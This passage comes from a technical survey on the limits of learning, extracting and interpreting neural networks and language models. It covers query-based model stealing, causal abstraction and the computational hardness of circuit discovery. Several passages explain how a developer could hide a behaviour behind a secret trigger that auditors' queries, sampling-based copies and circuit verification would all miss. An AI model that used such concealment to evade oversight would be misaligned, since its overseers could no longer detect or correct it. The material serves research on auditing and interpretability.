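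The proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program. A single activation can store a stack of bits *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, … as the number *w*₁/4 + *w*₂/4² + *w*₃/4³ + …, and two stacks are enough to simulate any computer. The alphabet has one letter, *a*. A one-state automaton that stops with probability 1/2 before each letter gives the string of *n* *a*'s probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For any program, one can build a network that gives the same probabilities as long as the program is running and different ones once it halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

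Marzouk and de la Higuera list a similar question about ordinary automata as open. Suppose a network accepts a string whenever the number it assigns to that string is at least some threshold. Can an algorithm decide whether the network accepts the same strings as a given finite automaton? The answer seems to be no, because the same paper shows that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network accepts any string at all. A network that accepts nothing is equivalent to an automaton that rejects everything, so an algorithm for the first question would also answer the second. In the password assistant example, the second question corresponds to whether "it always refuses" is exactly right.

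Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle compare all of them with the automaton. Even with unlimited precision, an algorithm can determine whether the network and the automaton differ by more than *c* on any string, provided that each model assigns probabilities that add up to 1. The algorithm compares the two on a growing list of strings until the list has a total probability of at least 1 − *c* under both models. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most *c* under each model, so the two cannot differ by more than *c* on it. For a real language model, however, the list could be far too long to finish.

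The comparison remains hard even when the strings have limited length. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that deciding whether the automaton's and the network's probabilities differ by more than *c* on some string up to a given length is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even for networks that store each number in a few bits. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the automaton, which assigns a higher probability to a string the more of the puzzle's conditions it satisfies. One can then tell from the largest difference between the two probabilities whether any string satisfies all the conditions.

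The network in this proof has only two hidden units and no memory, and it gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is probabilistic and can follow many paths while reading the same string. This proof would not work for a deterministic automaton, in which each string follows only one path.

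## Which kinds of model can be learned efficiently

Most functions have no short faithful description for a learner to find. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs of 20 bits, so the number of functions that assign yes or no to each input is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. A description is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2ᵐ strings shorter than *m* bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand can therefore have a description shorter than 1,048,566 bits, which is only ten bits less than the full table of answers. This holds for any description language, because the argument only counts descriptions.

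Allowing errors helps less than one might expect. Let *N* be the number of inputs. A description that may be wrong on a fraction ε of them covers at most 2 to the power of *H*(ε)*N* functions, where

*H*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If a description may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, nearly every function still needs about (1 − *H*(ε))*N* bits. That is about 964,000 bits when ε is 1% and about 557,000 when ε is 10%.

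Trained networks need not resemble these typical functions. A network with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 1,101 weights and offsets, which determine everything it does. At 16 bits each, they take up 17,616 bits, making them a description about 60 times shorter than the table. A typical function's answers on some inputs give no information about its answers on others, so nobody could predict those better than by tossing a coin. A network that classifies 95% of new examples correctly must therefore also have picked up some regularity in the task, at least for inputs like those examples.

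But a regular function can still be too complicated for a person to describe briefly. Suppose a language model has memorized the birth dates of a million people. Listing them takes about 15 million bits. The description "it gives the person's true date of birth" is much shorter, but it only helps a reader who has a register of births. It also omits the model's mistakes, which may have no pattern.

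Some targets, such as the password assistant, have short descriptions. Whether a learner can find one in a reasonable time depends on the class of targets and on whether the learner can choose its inputs.

### Hard from examples, easy with queries

Suppose an investigator has a fixed list of labeled words and wants the smallest finite automaton that agrees with all of them. A large enough automaton can always memorize the list, but a small one is a better explanation and more likely to label other words correctly. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that finding a fairly small one is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with at most *n*² states, where *n* is the number of states in the smallest, and the same is true for *n*¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of *n*.

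The difficulty comes from gaps in the list. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin showed in 1973 that the smallest automaton is easy to find when the list contains every word up to a given length, but the size of such a list grows exponentially with that length.

These theorems apply to learners that have to write down an automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that predicting the target's answers by any other method is also hard, if certain codes are secure. One of these codes is RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a number *x* with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt the result. Suppose the target is a machine that contains the private key and outputs the last bit of *x* when given the encrypted version. An attacker can produce any number of labeled examples without the private key by choosing *x* first and then encrypting it. A learner that could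 use these examples to predict the labels of new ones even slightly better than chance would break RSA.

The remaining step is to fit the decryption into a finite automaton of moderate size. Kearns and Valiant did this by changing the input format. Each example includes a series of powers of the encrypted number, which the attacker can compute, so the automaton has less work to do. The example also repeats this information many times so that an automaton with little memory can reread it.

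L\* learns the same automaton to the PAC standard in polynomial time, using random samples in place of equivalence queries. It can do so because it chooses its own inputs. The decrypting automaton is designed for inputs that repeat the same information, and L\* can tell its states apart by giving it repetitions that do not match or by stopping it halfway. Such inputs would never appear in a collection of encrypted messages. An investigator who can run experiments on an automaton therefore has a very large advantage over one who has only logs.

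The advantage disappears for slightly richer classes. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov (1995) studied learners that have both random examples and membership queries. They proved that no polynomial-time learner can predict Boolean formulas, nondeterministic automata, context-free grammars or intersections of several deterministic automata if at least one of three problems is intractable: inverting RSA, factoring a certain type of whole number, or recognizing squares in arithmetic modulo a composite number.

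The intersections are perhaps the most surprising item on the list, since L\* can learn each of the automata separately. But an investigator who sees only whether all of them accept, as with software made of several simple checks, is querying one combined machine. If there are *k* automata with *n* states each, that machine can have up to *n*ᵏ states, and the number of queries L\* needs grows with its size.

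Angluin and Kharitonov also considered rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", which is how people often write descriptions. It was unknown whether such rules are learnable from examples alone. They proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then either a learner can predict these rules without queries, or it cannot predict them even with queries. Their construction uses digital signatures. The target's output is informative only for inputs that carry a valid signature. The random examples carry one, but the learner cannot forge a signature for a new input, so its queries reveal nothing. A developer could similarly hide a behavior in a neural network behind a trigger that no investigator could produce.

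### ReLU networks with one, two and six hidden layers

A network of ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, which produces a kink in the graph. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) uses these kinks to reconstruct networks exactly from queries. For a single hidden layer, the procedure is roughly as follows.

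1. Pick a line through the input space and compare the slope of the output at different points. Where the slopes differ, there is a kink in between, and a binary search locates it.
2. With *d* inputs, *d* + 1 queries on each side of the kink determine the two linear functions that meet there. Their difference gives the unit's weights and offset, apart from the sign.
3. If the sign is wrong, the reconstruction is off by a linear function. After finding all the units, correct for this by adding one more linear term.

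For example, the function 2·ReLU(*x* − 3) is 0 up to *x* = 3 and 2*x* − 6 after that. The difference between the two pieces is 2*x* − 6, and applying ReLU to it gives the original function. If the learner chose the opposite sign, it would get ReLU(6 − 2*x*), which differs from the original by 2*x* − 6.

Copying a network with *d* inputs and *d*₁ hidden units takes on the order of *d*₁*d* + *d*₁ log(1/δ) queries, where δ measures how well separated the kinks are. For 784 inputs and 100 units, *d*₁*d* is only 78,400. The theorem assumes that the weights are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as two units with kinks in exactly the same place. This assumption is mild, because adding a tiny random number to every weight almost certainly removes such coincidences. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm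 that works without this assumption, but its copy is only approximate, with a small average squared error on inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

The exact result covers every input, including rare ones. This is possible because each unit in a single hidden layer has a kink along a plane that divides the entire input space. Almost any line that is long enough crosses this plane, so queries along the line can detect the unit.

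A unit in a second hidden layer can stay off unless several first-layer units are in the right state at once, so its kinks may lie in only a tiny region of the input space. Daniely and Granot can still reconstruct many networks with two hidden layers, under two further assumptions. The first layer must have no more units than the network has inputs, and a change in any first-layer unit's output must always affect the final output. The second assumption holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. It fails for a combination lock built from ReLU units, because that network outputs zero almost everywhere and small changes in its first-layer units usually don't affect that output.

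With more layers, even approximate learning becomes infeasible in the worst case. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a learner that can query the network at any point. The proof relies on pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions without the key. An efficient learner without the key therefore can't predict a pseudorandom function's value at a new point noticeably better than chance, because doing so would distinguish it from a random function, whose values at new points are unpredictable.

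Pseudorandom functions work on bits, whereas the network takes real numbers. If *f* is the pseudorandom function and *z* the list of inputs, the network computes

ReLU(*f*(*R*(*z*)) − *B*(*z*)).

*R* turns each positive number into a 1 and each negative number into a 0. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so *R* gives intermediate values for inputs very close to zero, and the penalty *B* forces the network's output to zero for those inputs. Anyone who can query *f* can therefore work out the network's output at any *z* from a single value of *f*. Real-valued queries thus give the learner no more information than queries to *f*, which are useless without the key.

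Six hidden layers are enough for this if the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption holds. The assumption is that, in a suitable form of modular arithmetic, someone who sees the powers *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ of a number *g* cannot efficiently tell *g*ᵃᵇ from a random power of *g*. Some fixed number of layers is also enough under the Learning with Errors (LWE) assumption. Here the secret is a list of numbers *w*, and an attacker sees random lists *x* together with *w* · *x* plus a small random error, all modulo some number *q*. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these values from random numbers.

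Such a network has a short faithful description, namely the formula for the pseudorandom function and its key. The queries contain enough information for a learner with unlimited time to identify the key by trying every possible one, but finding it efficiently is infeasible.

Neither the positive nor the negative results cover networks with three to five hidden layers, or those with two that do not meet Daniely and Granot's conditions. Learning becomes hard at a lower depth when the learner has only random samples. Chen and colleagues proved that networks with two hidden layers are already hard to learn from Gaussian samples, assuming that a version of LWE with rounding in place of random errors is hard. Here too, queries can make learning easy, since Daniely and Granot can use them to reconstruct many networks of that depth.

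The same paper proves, without a cryptographic assumption, that no statistical-query learner can efficiently learn all networks with two hidden layers. Statistical-query learners use only approximate averages over the examples. Noisy gradient descent, a simplified form of the usual training method, is one of them. Other methods can sometimes efficiently learn networks that these learners cannot. For example, the first proof of the theorem uses networks that compute parities (whether the number of 1s in some secret subset of the bits is odd), and a learner that uses individual examples can find the subset by solving a system of linear equations.

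If gradient descent cannot learn a pseudorandom function from data, a network trained that way is unlikely to contain one by accident, which gives an investigator some reason for optimism about ordinary networks. The argument is weaker for inputs unlike the training data, where the outputs may be an arbitrary by-product of training. It does not apply to networks in which a developer has set some of the weights by hand.

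### Which hardness assumptions survived 2026

Several assumptions about computational difficulty came under pressure in late 2026, and one fell. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula in which every condition involves three variables. It stated that every algorithm for formulas with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* > 0. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI published an algorithm in October whose running time is, apart from smaller factors, 2 raised to the power of

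*O*(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis as well, with a proof found by an internal Claude model.

Researchers had often used ETH to strengthen "no polynomial-time algorithm exists" into "every algorithm takes exponential time". These stronger claims have lost their support, though Computational Complexity points out that they may still be true. The theorems of Gold and of Pitt and Warmuth assume only that P ≠ NP, which the new algorithm leaves open. The algorithm is still far from polynomial-time, and it gives nothing new for many other NP problems because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

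On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but they said that the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and they urged a faster move to them. The schemes being replaced rely mainly on factoring and discrete logarithms, so the assumptions behind the results of Kearns and Valiant, the results of Angluin and Kharitonov, and the result for six-layer networks are the most likely to be affected. The theorems would be undermined only if the weaknesses allow a polynomial-time attack, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do until the details are public.

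A smaller advance would not be enough. For example, Satoru Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?") discusses a preprint from late November that gave a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm for discrete logarithms. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can also break DDH. But the hardness results were always compatible with subexponential algorithms, which had existed for decades for factoring and, in some settings, for discrete logarithms.

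LWE has held up better, but many practical schemes use structured versions of it, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the numbers follow an algebraic pattern that saves space. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded from Anthropic's lattice results that these versions are no longer hard for quantum computers in theory. The new attack takes about *n* to the power of log *n* steps, only a little more than polynomial, but it is far from practical. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest of the standardized schemes.

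The theorem about neural networks assumes unstructured LWE, and Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on mainstream unstructured systems. CIRG takes the findings as evidence that these systems are secure. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the theorem behind the refutation of ETH to derive a slightly subexponential classical attack on some structured versions of LWE. The running time of this attack is also far from polynomial.

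| Result | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a small automaton that fits given data is hard | P ≠ NP | open, as before |
| Automata are hard to predict from samples, and formulas are hard even with queries | RSA, factoring or similar | uncertain until the new weaknesses are public |
| ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard even with queries | DDH | uncertain for the same reason |
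| ReLU networks of some fixed depth are hard even with queries | LWE | no efficient attack known |
| Combination locks require exhaustive search | none | proved |

If one of these assumptions proved false, the theorem that depends on it would lose its support, but that would not give an investigator a learning algorithm. A type of network is hard to learn if it can compute a pseudorandom function, and pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Neural networks without a limit on depth are therefore hard to learn from queries unless nearly all of modern cryptography is insecure.

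### Language models with a simple hidden state

Worst-case results are a poor guide to real networks if those networks have structure that a learner can use. In language models, one candidate is that a fairly short list of numbers can summarize the effect of the preceding text on the model's later output.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts of *T* tokens. Each position in the text has a matrix with a column for every possible history *h* and a row for every possible continuation *f*. The entry is Pr[*f* | *h*], the probability that the model continues *h* with *f*. The model has rank *S* if, at every position, each column is a weighted sum of at most *S* fixed columns.

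Suppose a machine secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. After the first twenty tosses, whatever they were, the predictions for the rest are a mixture of the predictions for the two coins, weighted by how likely each coin is given those tosses. The matrix has over a million columns for these twenty-toss histories, but its rank is two. More generally, a hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and if it has *S* states, the rank is at most *S*.

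The learner may choose any history and receive a random continuation from the model. Liu and Moitra's algorithm makes a number of these queries polynomial in *S*, *T*, the vocabulary size and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it produces a copy within η of the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event.

The approach generalizes L\*, which needs one representative history for each distinct row of its observation table. This learner needs only enough representatives to express every other history as a weighted sum of them, so the number of states can be infinite as long as the rank is small.

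Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. After a few different prompts, a model's likely continuations hardly overlap, so no prompt's continuations are a mixture of the others'. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, therefore work with logarithms of probabilities. Let *M*(*z* | *h*) be the probability that the next token after *h* is *z*. The logit is

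*L*(*z* | *h*) = log *M*(*z* | *h*) − the average of log *M*(*y* | *h*) over all tokens *y*.

A logit matrix has a row for every history *h* and a column for every pair of a continuation *f* and a token *z*. Its entry is *L*(*z* | *hf*), the logit of *z* after *h* followed by *f*. A model has logit rank *d* if none of its logit matrices has rank above *d*. This is essentially equivalent to having a hidden state of *d* numbers, where each new token multiplies the state by a token-specific matrix and another matrix converts the state into the next logits. In a finite automaton, each symbol also determines how the state changes, but the state is one item from a finite list.

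Low logit rank does not make a model easy to learn from samples. Even models of rank two include noisy parities, in which the model outputs the parity of a secret subset of the preceding bits but is sometimes wrong. Researchers widely believe that these are hard to learn from random examples. They are easy to learn with queries, because one can change one bit at a time and see whether the more likely output changes. For 100 bits, 101 queries reveal the subset if each query returns the output probabilities.

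Golowich and colleagues give their learner a logit oracle, which takes any sequence of tokens and returns the log probability of every possible next token. Some commercial interfaces provide this. It is much more informative than a membership query. If a model has a one in a billion chance of beginning its reply with a particular token, one query to the oracle reveals this, whereas someone who only samples replies would need about a billion samples to see that token once.

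Their algorithm alternates between building a model and looking for mistakes in it.

1. For each position in the text, the learner keeps a small set of test continuations. It samples histories from the model, queries how the logits respond to each test continuation, and selects a few histories as a basis.
2. It samples new texts from the model and tries to express each initial part of them as a weighted sum of basis histories. It solves for all the weights in a text together and limits their size. Otherwise, small errors could grow exponentially with the length of the text.
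3. It checks the results against further continuations sampled from the model. If the predicted logits are wrong for some continuation, the learner adds it to the test set and starts again.

A failed check works like a counterexample in L\*. Each failure reveals a direction in the *d*-dimensional space that the earlier tests missed, so the number of failures at each position is roughly proportional to *d*.

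This provably takes polynomial time and also works for models whose logit matrices are only close to rank *d*. In that case, the total variation distance between the copy and the original is bounded by a polynomial in the approximation error, *d*, *T* and the vocabulary size. In a demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 model from TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. The learned model produced mostly readable sentences, with some odd wording such as "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

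### How far real models are from the theorem

The guarantee is useful only if the average error of the best rank-*d* approximation is at most about 1/*d*ᶜ, where *c* is a sufficiently large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. For ranks between 5 and 500, the error fell roughly as 1/*d*⁰·¹.

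With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. Reducing the error to a tenth of its value at rank 500 would take a rank of five trillion. Raising the rank also tightens the requirement faster than it reduces the error. Leaving constants aside, 1/*d*⁰·¹ is 0.54 at rank 500, but even *C* = 1 would require 0.002. At rank five million, 1/*d*⁰·¹ is 0.21 and the requirement is 0.0000002. If the trend continues, the theorem does not apply to this model at any rank.

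Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and present the result as a starting point. Their measurements do support the weaker claim that the logits have far more structure than the probabilities. The error also hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the matrix, which suggests it would stay similar for a larger one. Perhaps a better algorithm could work with the slow decay seen in real models, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

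Even if a model met the condition, this learner could miss how it behaves after a secret phrase. Total variation weights each text by how often the model would produce it. If the model would produce a phrase with probability *p*, and the copy is within η of the model, the copy's behavior after that phrase may still be wrong by up to about 2η/*p*. For a random five-token phrase with *p* = 10⁻²⁵, η would have to be below 10⁻²⁵ for the guarantee to limit this error. As with random sampling, the guarantee does not protect against a user who knows the phrase.

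The algorithm is also very unlikely to try the phrase, because each of its queries consists of two passages from texts that the model produced, with one arbitrary token after each. This restriction strengthens the theorem, which needs the logits to be close to low rank only on such sequences, but it also means that an auditor's search would leave out any trigger that the model would practically never write itself.

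The algorithm produces only a copy of the model. The copy consists of basis histories, test continuations and tables of logits, and it solves an optimization problem to generate each token. It contains no high-level rule such as "refuses unless the phrase has appeared". Daniely and Granot's exact reconstruction gets every rare input right, but it is also only a copy, in the form of another set of weights.

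## Whether access to the internals singles out one explanation

An investigator who has a network's weights, whether the original or an exact copy, still needs a high-level explanation of its behavior. White-box access lets the investigator read activations and change them partway through a run, which is impossible from outside. These queries can distinguish networks that behave identically, but often several explanations of how a single network works still fit the results.

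*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two networks that are easier to tell apart by looking inside. One has feedback connections among its units, and the other is a simple chain. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, it takes about 17 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right network. Recording four units reduces this to about four trials.

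### Circuits, interventions and causal abstraction

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that can reproduce the network's behavior when the other components are switched off or held at fixed values. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a circuit from an interpretation, which is a much smaller causal graph that explains what the components compute.

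To test an interpretation, researchers intervene on the network. In an interchange intervention, they run it on a base input and a donor input, copy some internal values from the donor run into the base run, and let the base run finish. The interpretation should predict the resulting output.

Suppose a network reads three bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The output is *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₃, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One algorithm first computes *p* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and outputs *p* ⊕ *x*₃. Suppose also that the network has two hidden units, *h*₁ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₃.

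For the base input 100, *p* is 1 and the output is 1. For the donor input 110, *p* is 0. The algorithm predicts that giving the base run the donor's *p* will change its output to 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Copying *h*₁ from the donor run does change the output to 0, and the algorithm's predictions are also correct for every other pair of inputs.

A rival algorithm first computes *q* = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₃ and then outputs *x*₁ ⊕ *q*. It gives the same outputs, so behavior alone cannot rule it out, but reading the activations can. The inputs 000 and 110 both set the hidden units to (0, 0), although *q* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so this hidden layer does not encode *q*.

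Causal abstraction is the general form of this test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it with two maps. The map τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on those variables into one on the network. The algorithm abstracts the network if

τ(state of the network on *x* under ω(*i*)) = state of the algorithm on *x* under *i*

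for every input *x* and every intervention *i* considered. In practice, researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the algorithm predicts the network's output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that such agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. For that, one needs an alignment, which assigns each variable its own block of the network's internal values.

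### Several explanations that all pass

A second network for the same three-bit task has a hidden layer that merely copies the input, so *h*₁ = *x*₁, *h*₂ = *x*₂ and *h*₃ = *x*₃, and the next layer computes the answer in one step. If one assigns *p* to the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂), copying both units from a donor run has exactly the effect that the first algorithm predicts. The rival algorithm also passes every test if one instead assigns *q* to (*h*₂, *h*₃), and so does a third algorithm if one assigns its first step, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₃, to (*h*₁, *h*₃). All three pass even though the network computes none of these intermediate values.

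If each variable had to occupy a single unit, all three algorithms would fail on the second network, but the first algorithm would still pass on the first network. This requirement is too strict for most real networks, which often spread a variable over many units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual alternative, distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for suitable combinations of units.

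Circuits are ambiguous too. In an example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a network takes two bits and combines six components with exclusive or:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ each |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ each |
| *v*₆ | *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂, which is always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the output is *x*₂. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 give the right output on all four inputs. Five of these are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller subset that works. One is *v*₁ alone, which copies *x*₂. The other four pair *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅ and compute *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂).

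The smallest circuit is *v*₁, but choosing it for its size can mislead someone who wants to edit the network. Although the circuit *v*₁ works without *v*₂, removing *v*₂ from the full network changes the output to *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂.

Trained networks can be just as ambiguous. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one network that computed exclusive or, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, on average, about 536 valid ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. When they started from algorithms and searched the network for matches, several algorithms matched perfectly, and a single algorithm could match in several places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remained even when circuits had to be both faithful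 and minimal.

These networks have very few possible inputs, so few tests could rule out an explanation. In larger models, the answer is sometimes unique, at least for a narrower question. He et al. studied six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). The task was to finish sentences like "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom handed a ticket to" with the name that appears only once. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last word, when copied in from a run on a different sentence, make the model prefer that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time.

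In OpenAI's original model, the smallest such set has three heads. In each of the five other models, which differ only in their random starting point, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. The pair of heads that carries the answer is therefore unique in each of those five models, but identifying it shows only where the answer passes through at the end and leaves open how the model worked it out. If the threshold is 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models need three heads.

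### Maps that can make any algorithm fit

Distributed alignment search uses an invertible function, the alignment map, to turn a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Researchers swap some of these numbers between two runs and use the inverse map to return to ordinary activations. The original method allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task abstracts any network that solves it, provided that

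- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can,
- every layer gives different activations for different inputs,
- every output can be reached from some activations in each layer, and
- the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof relies on a layer's activations identifying the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore relabel the activations so that one block of numbers holds whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Swapping these blocks often produces combinations that don't arise from any real input, but the map can send these combinations to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

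The theorem assumes that the network and the algorithm already give the same outputs, so it undermines claims about the network's mechanism but not about its behavior. It also requires layers to preserve all information about the input, which is less demanding than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet this condition.

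In their experiments, a perfect fit was possible even for networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the same kind of name-completion sentences, using an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With a neural network as the alignment map, the algorithm achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. An eight-layer map also gave almost perfect interchange-intervention accuracy throughout the largest model's training, although that model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps.

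An untrained network still passes information about its input from layer to layer, and a map with enough capacity can learn the remaining computation. In that case, a perfect score reflects what the map has learned and is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### Treating an explanation as an inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gets its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Methods for interpreting networks can also find plausible structure in random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as the results of statistical inference. An investigator would specify three things:

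- a distribution μ over queries, including interventions, that the explanation should answer,
- a set *E* of admissible explanations, and
- a measure *D* of how far a predicted answer is from the true one.

If *a*(*q*) is the network's answer to a query *q* and *a*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* predicts, the error of *e* is the average of *D*(*a*(*q*), *a*ₑ(*q*)) over queries drawn from μ. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of *E* has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences between members.

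This shows why two different remedies worked in the three-bit example. Outputs alone could not separate the two algorithms on the first network, but reading the hidden units added a query that did. On the second network, three algorithms fit every available query perfectly, and only a narrower *E*, which required each variable to be in one unit, excluded them. Removing queries cannot help, because it can add to the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never reduce it.

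Sometimes neither remedy is enough. In Hadad and colleagues' example, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are exact duplicates, so no measure of simplicity can distinguish them. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

It also recommends running every method on a randomized version of the network. This test would have shown that the perfect scores on untrained language models were meaningless. Passing it is only weak evidence for an explanation, though, because two incompatible explanations can both do much better on the trained network than on a random one.

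### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when the evidence would single out one circuit, finding it may take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved this for multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers. Finding a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network is NP-complete for a single given input. If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that is probably harder still.

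The second version is harder because one run can check a circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs may require searching for a counterexample. That check is an equivalence query with a circuit in place of a written description. Full access to the weights makes the query well defined, but answering it can still take a lot of computation.

An investigator who has found one small circuit can't easily count the others. The counting problem is #P-complete even for a single input, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. When there are many sufficient circuits, it would be useful to know what they have in common, but finding a small set of units that they all use is also NP-hard.

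The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is small, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different.

A weaker goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. One can be found by listing the units in any order and removing more and more of them from the front. The circuit works with all its units and fails with none, so at some point removing one more unit breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million units. The resulting circuit may include many useless units. In the six-component example, the first five components are quasi-minimal because removing *v*₁ breaks them, but *v*₁ alone would work. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods mostly find circuits of this kind, which would explain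 why their results vary so much.

These are worst-case theorems, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Guarantees for circuits

Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit matches its network on infinitely many inputs close to known ones. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then bounds how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in a small region around each given image. They compared circuits found this way with circuits that had only passed tests on sampled inputs.

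| Images | Sample-tested circuits that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the sample-tested circuits did not match their network even on inputs very close to the ones used to find them, which is strong evidence against relying on samples. All of the verified circuits did match, and they were only slightly larger. But verification works only for small networks so far, and it doesn't cover inputs far from the known images, where a secret trigger could be.

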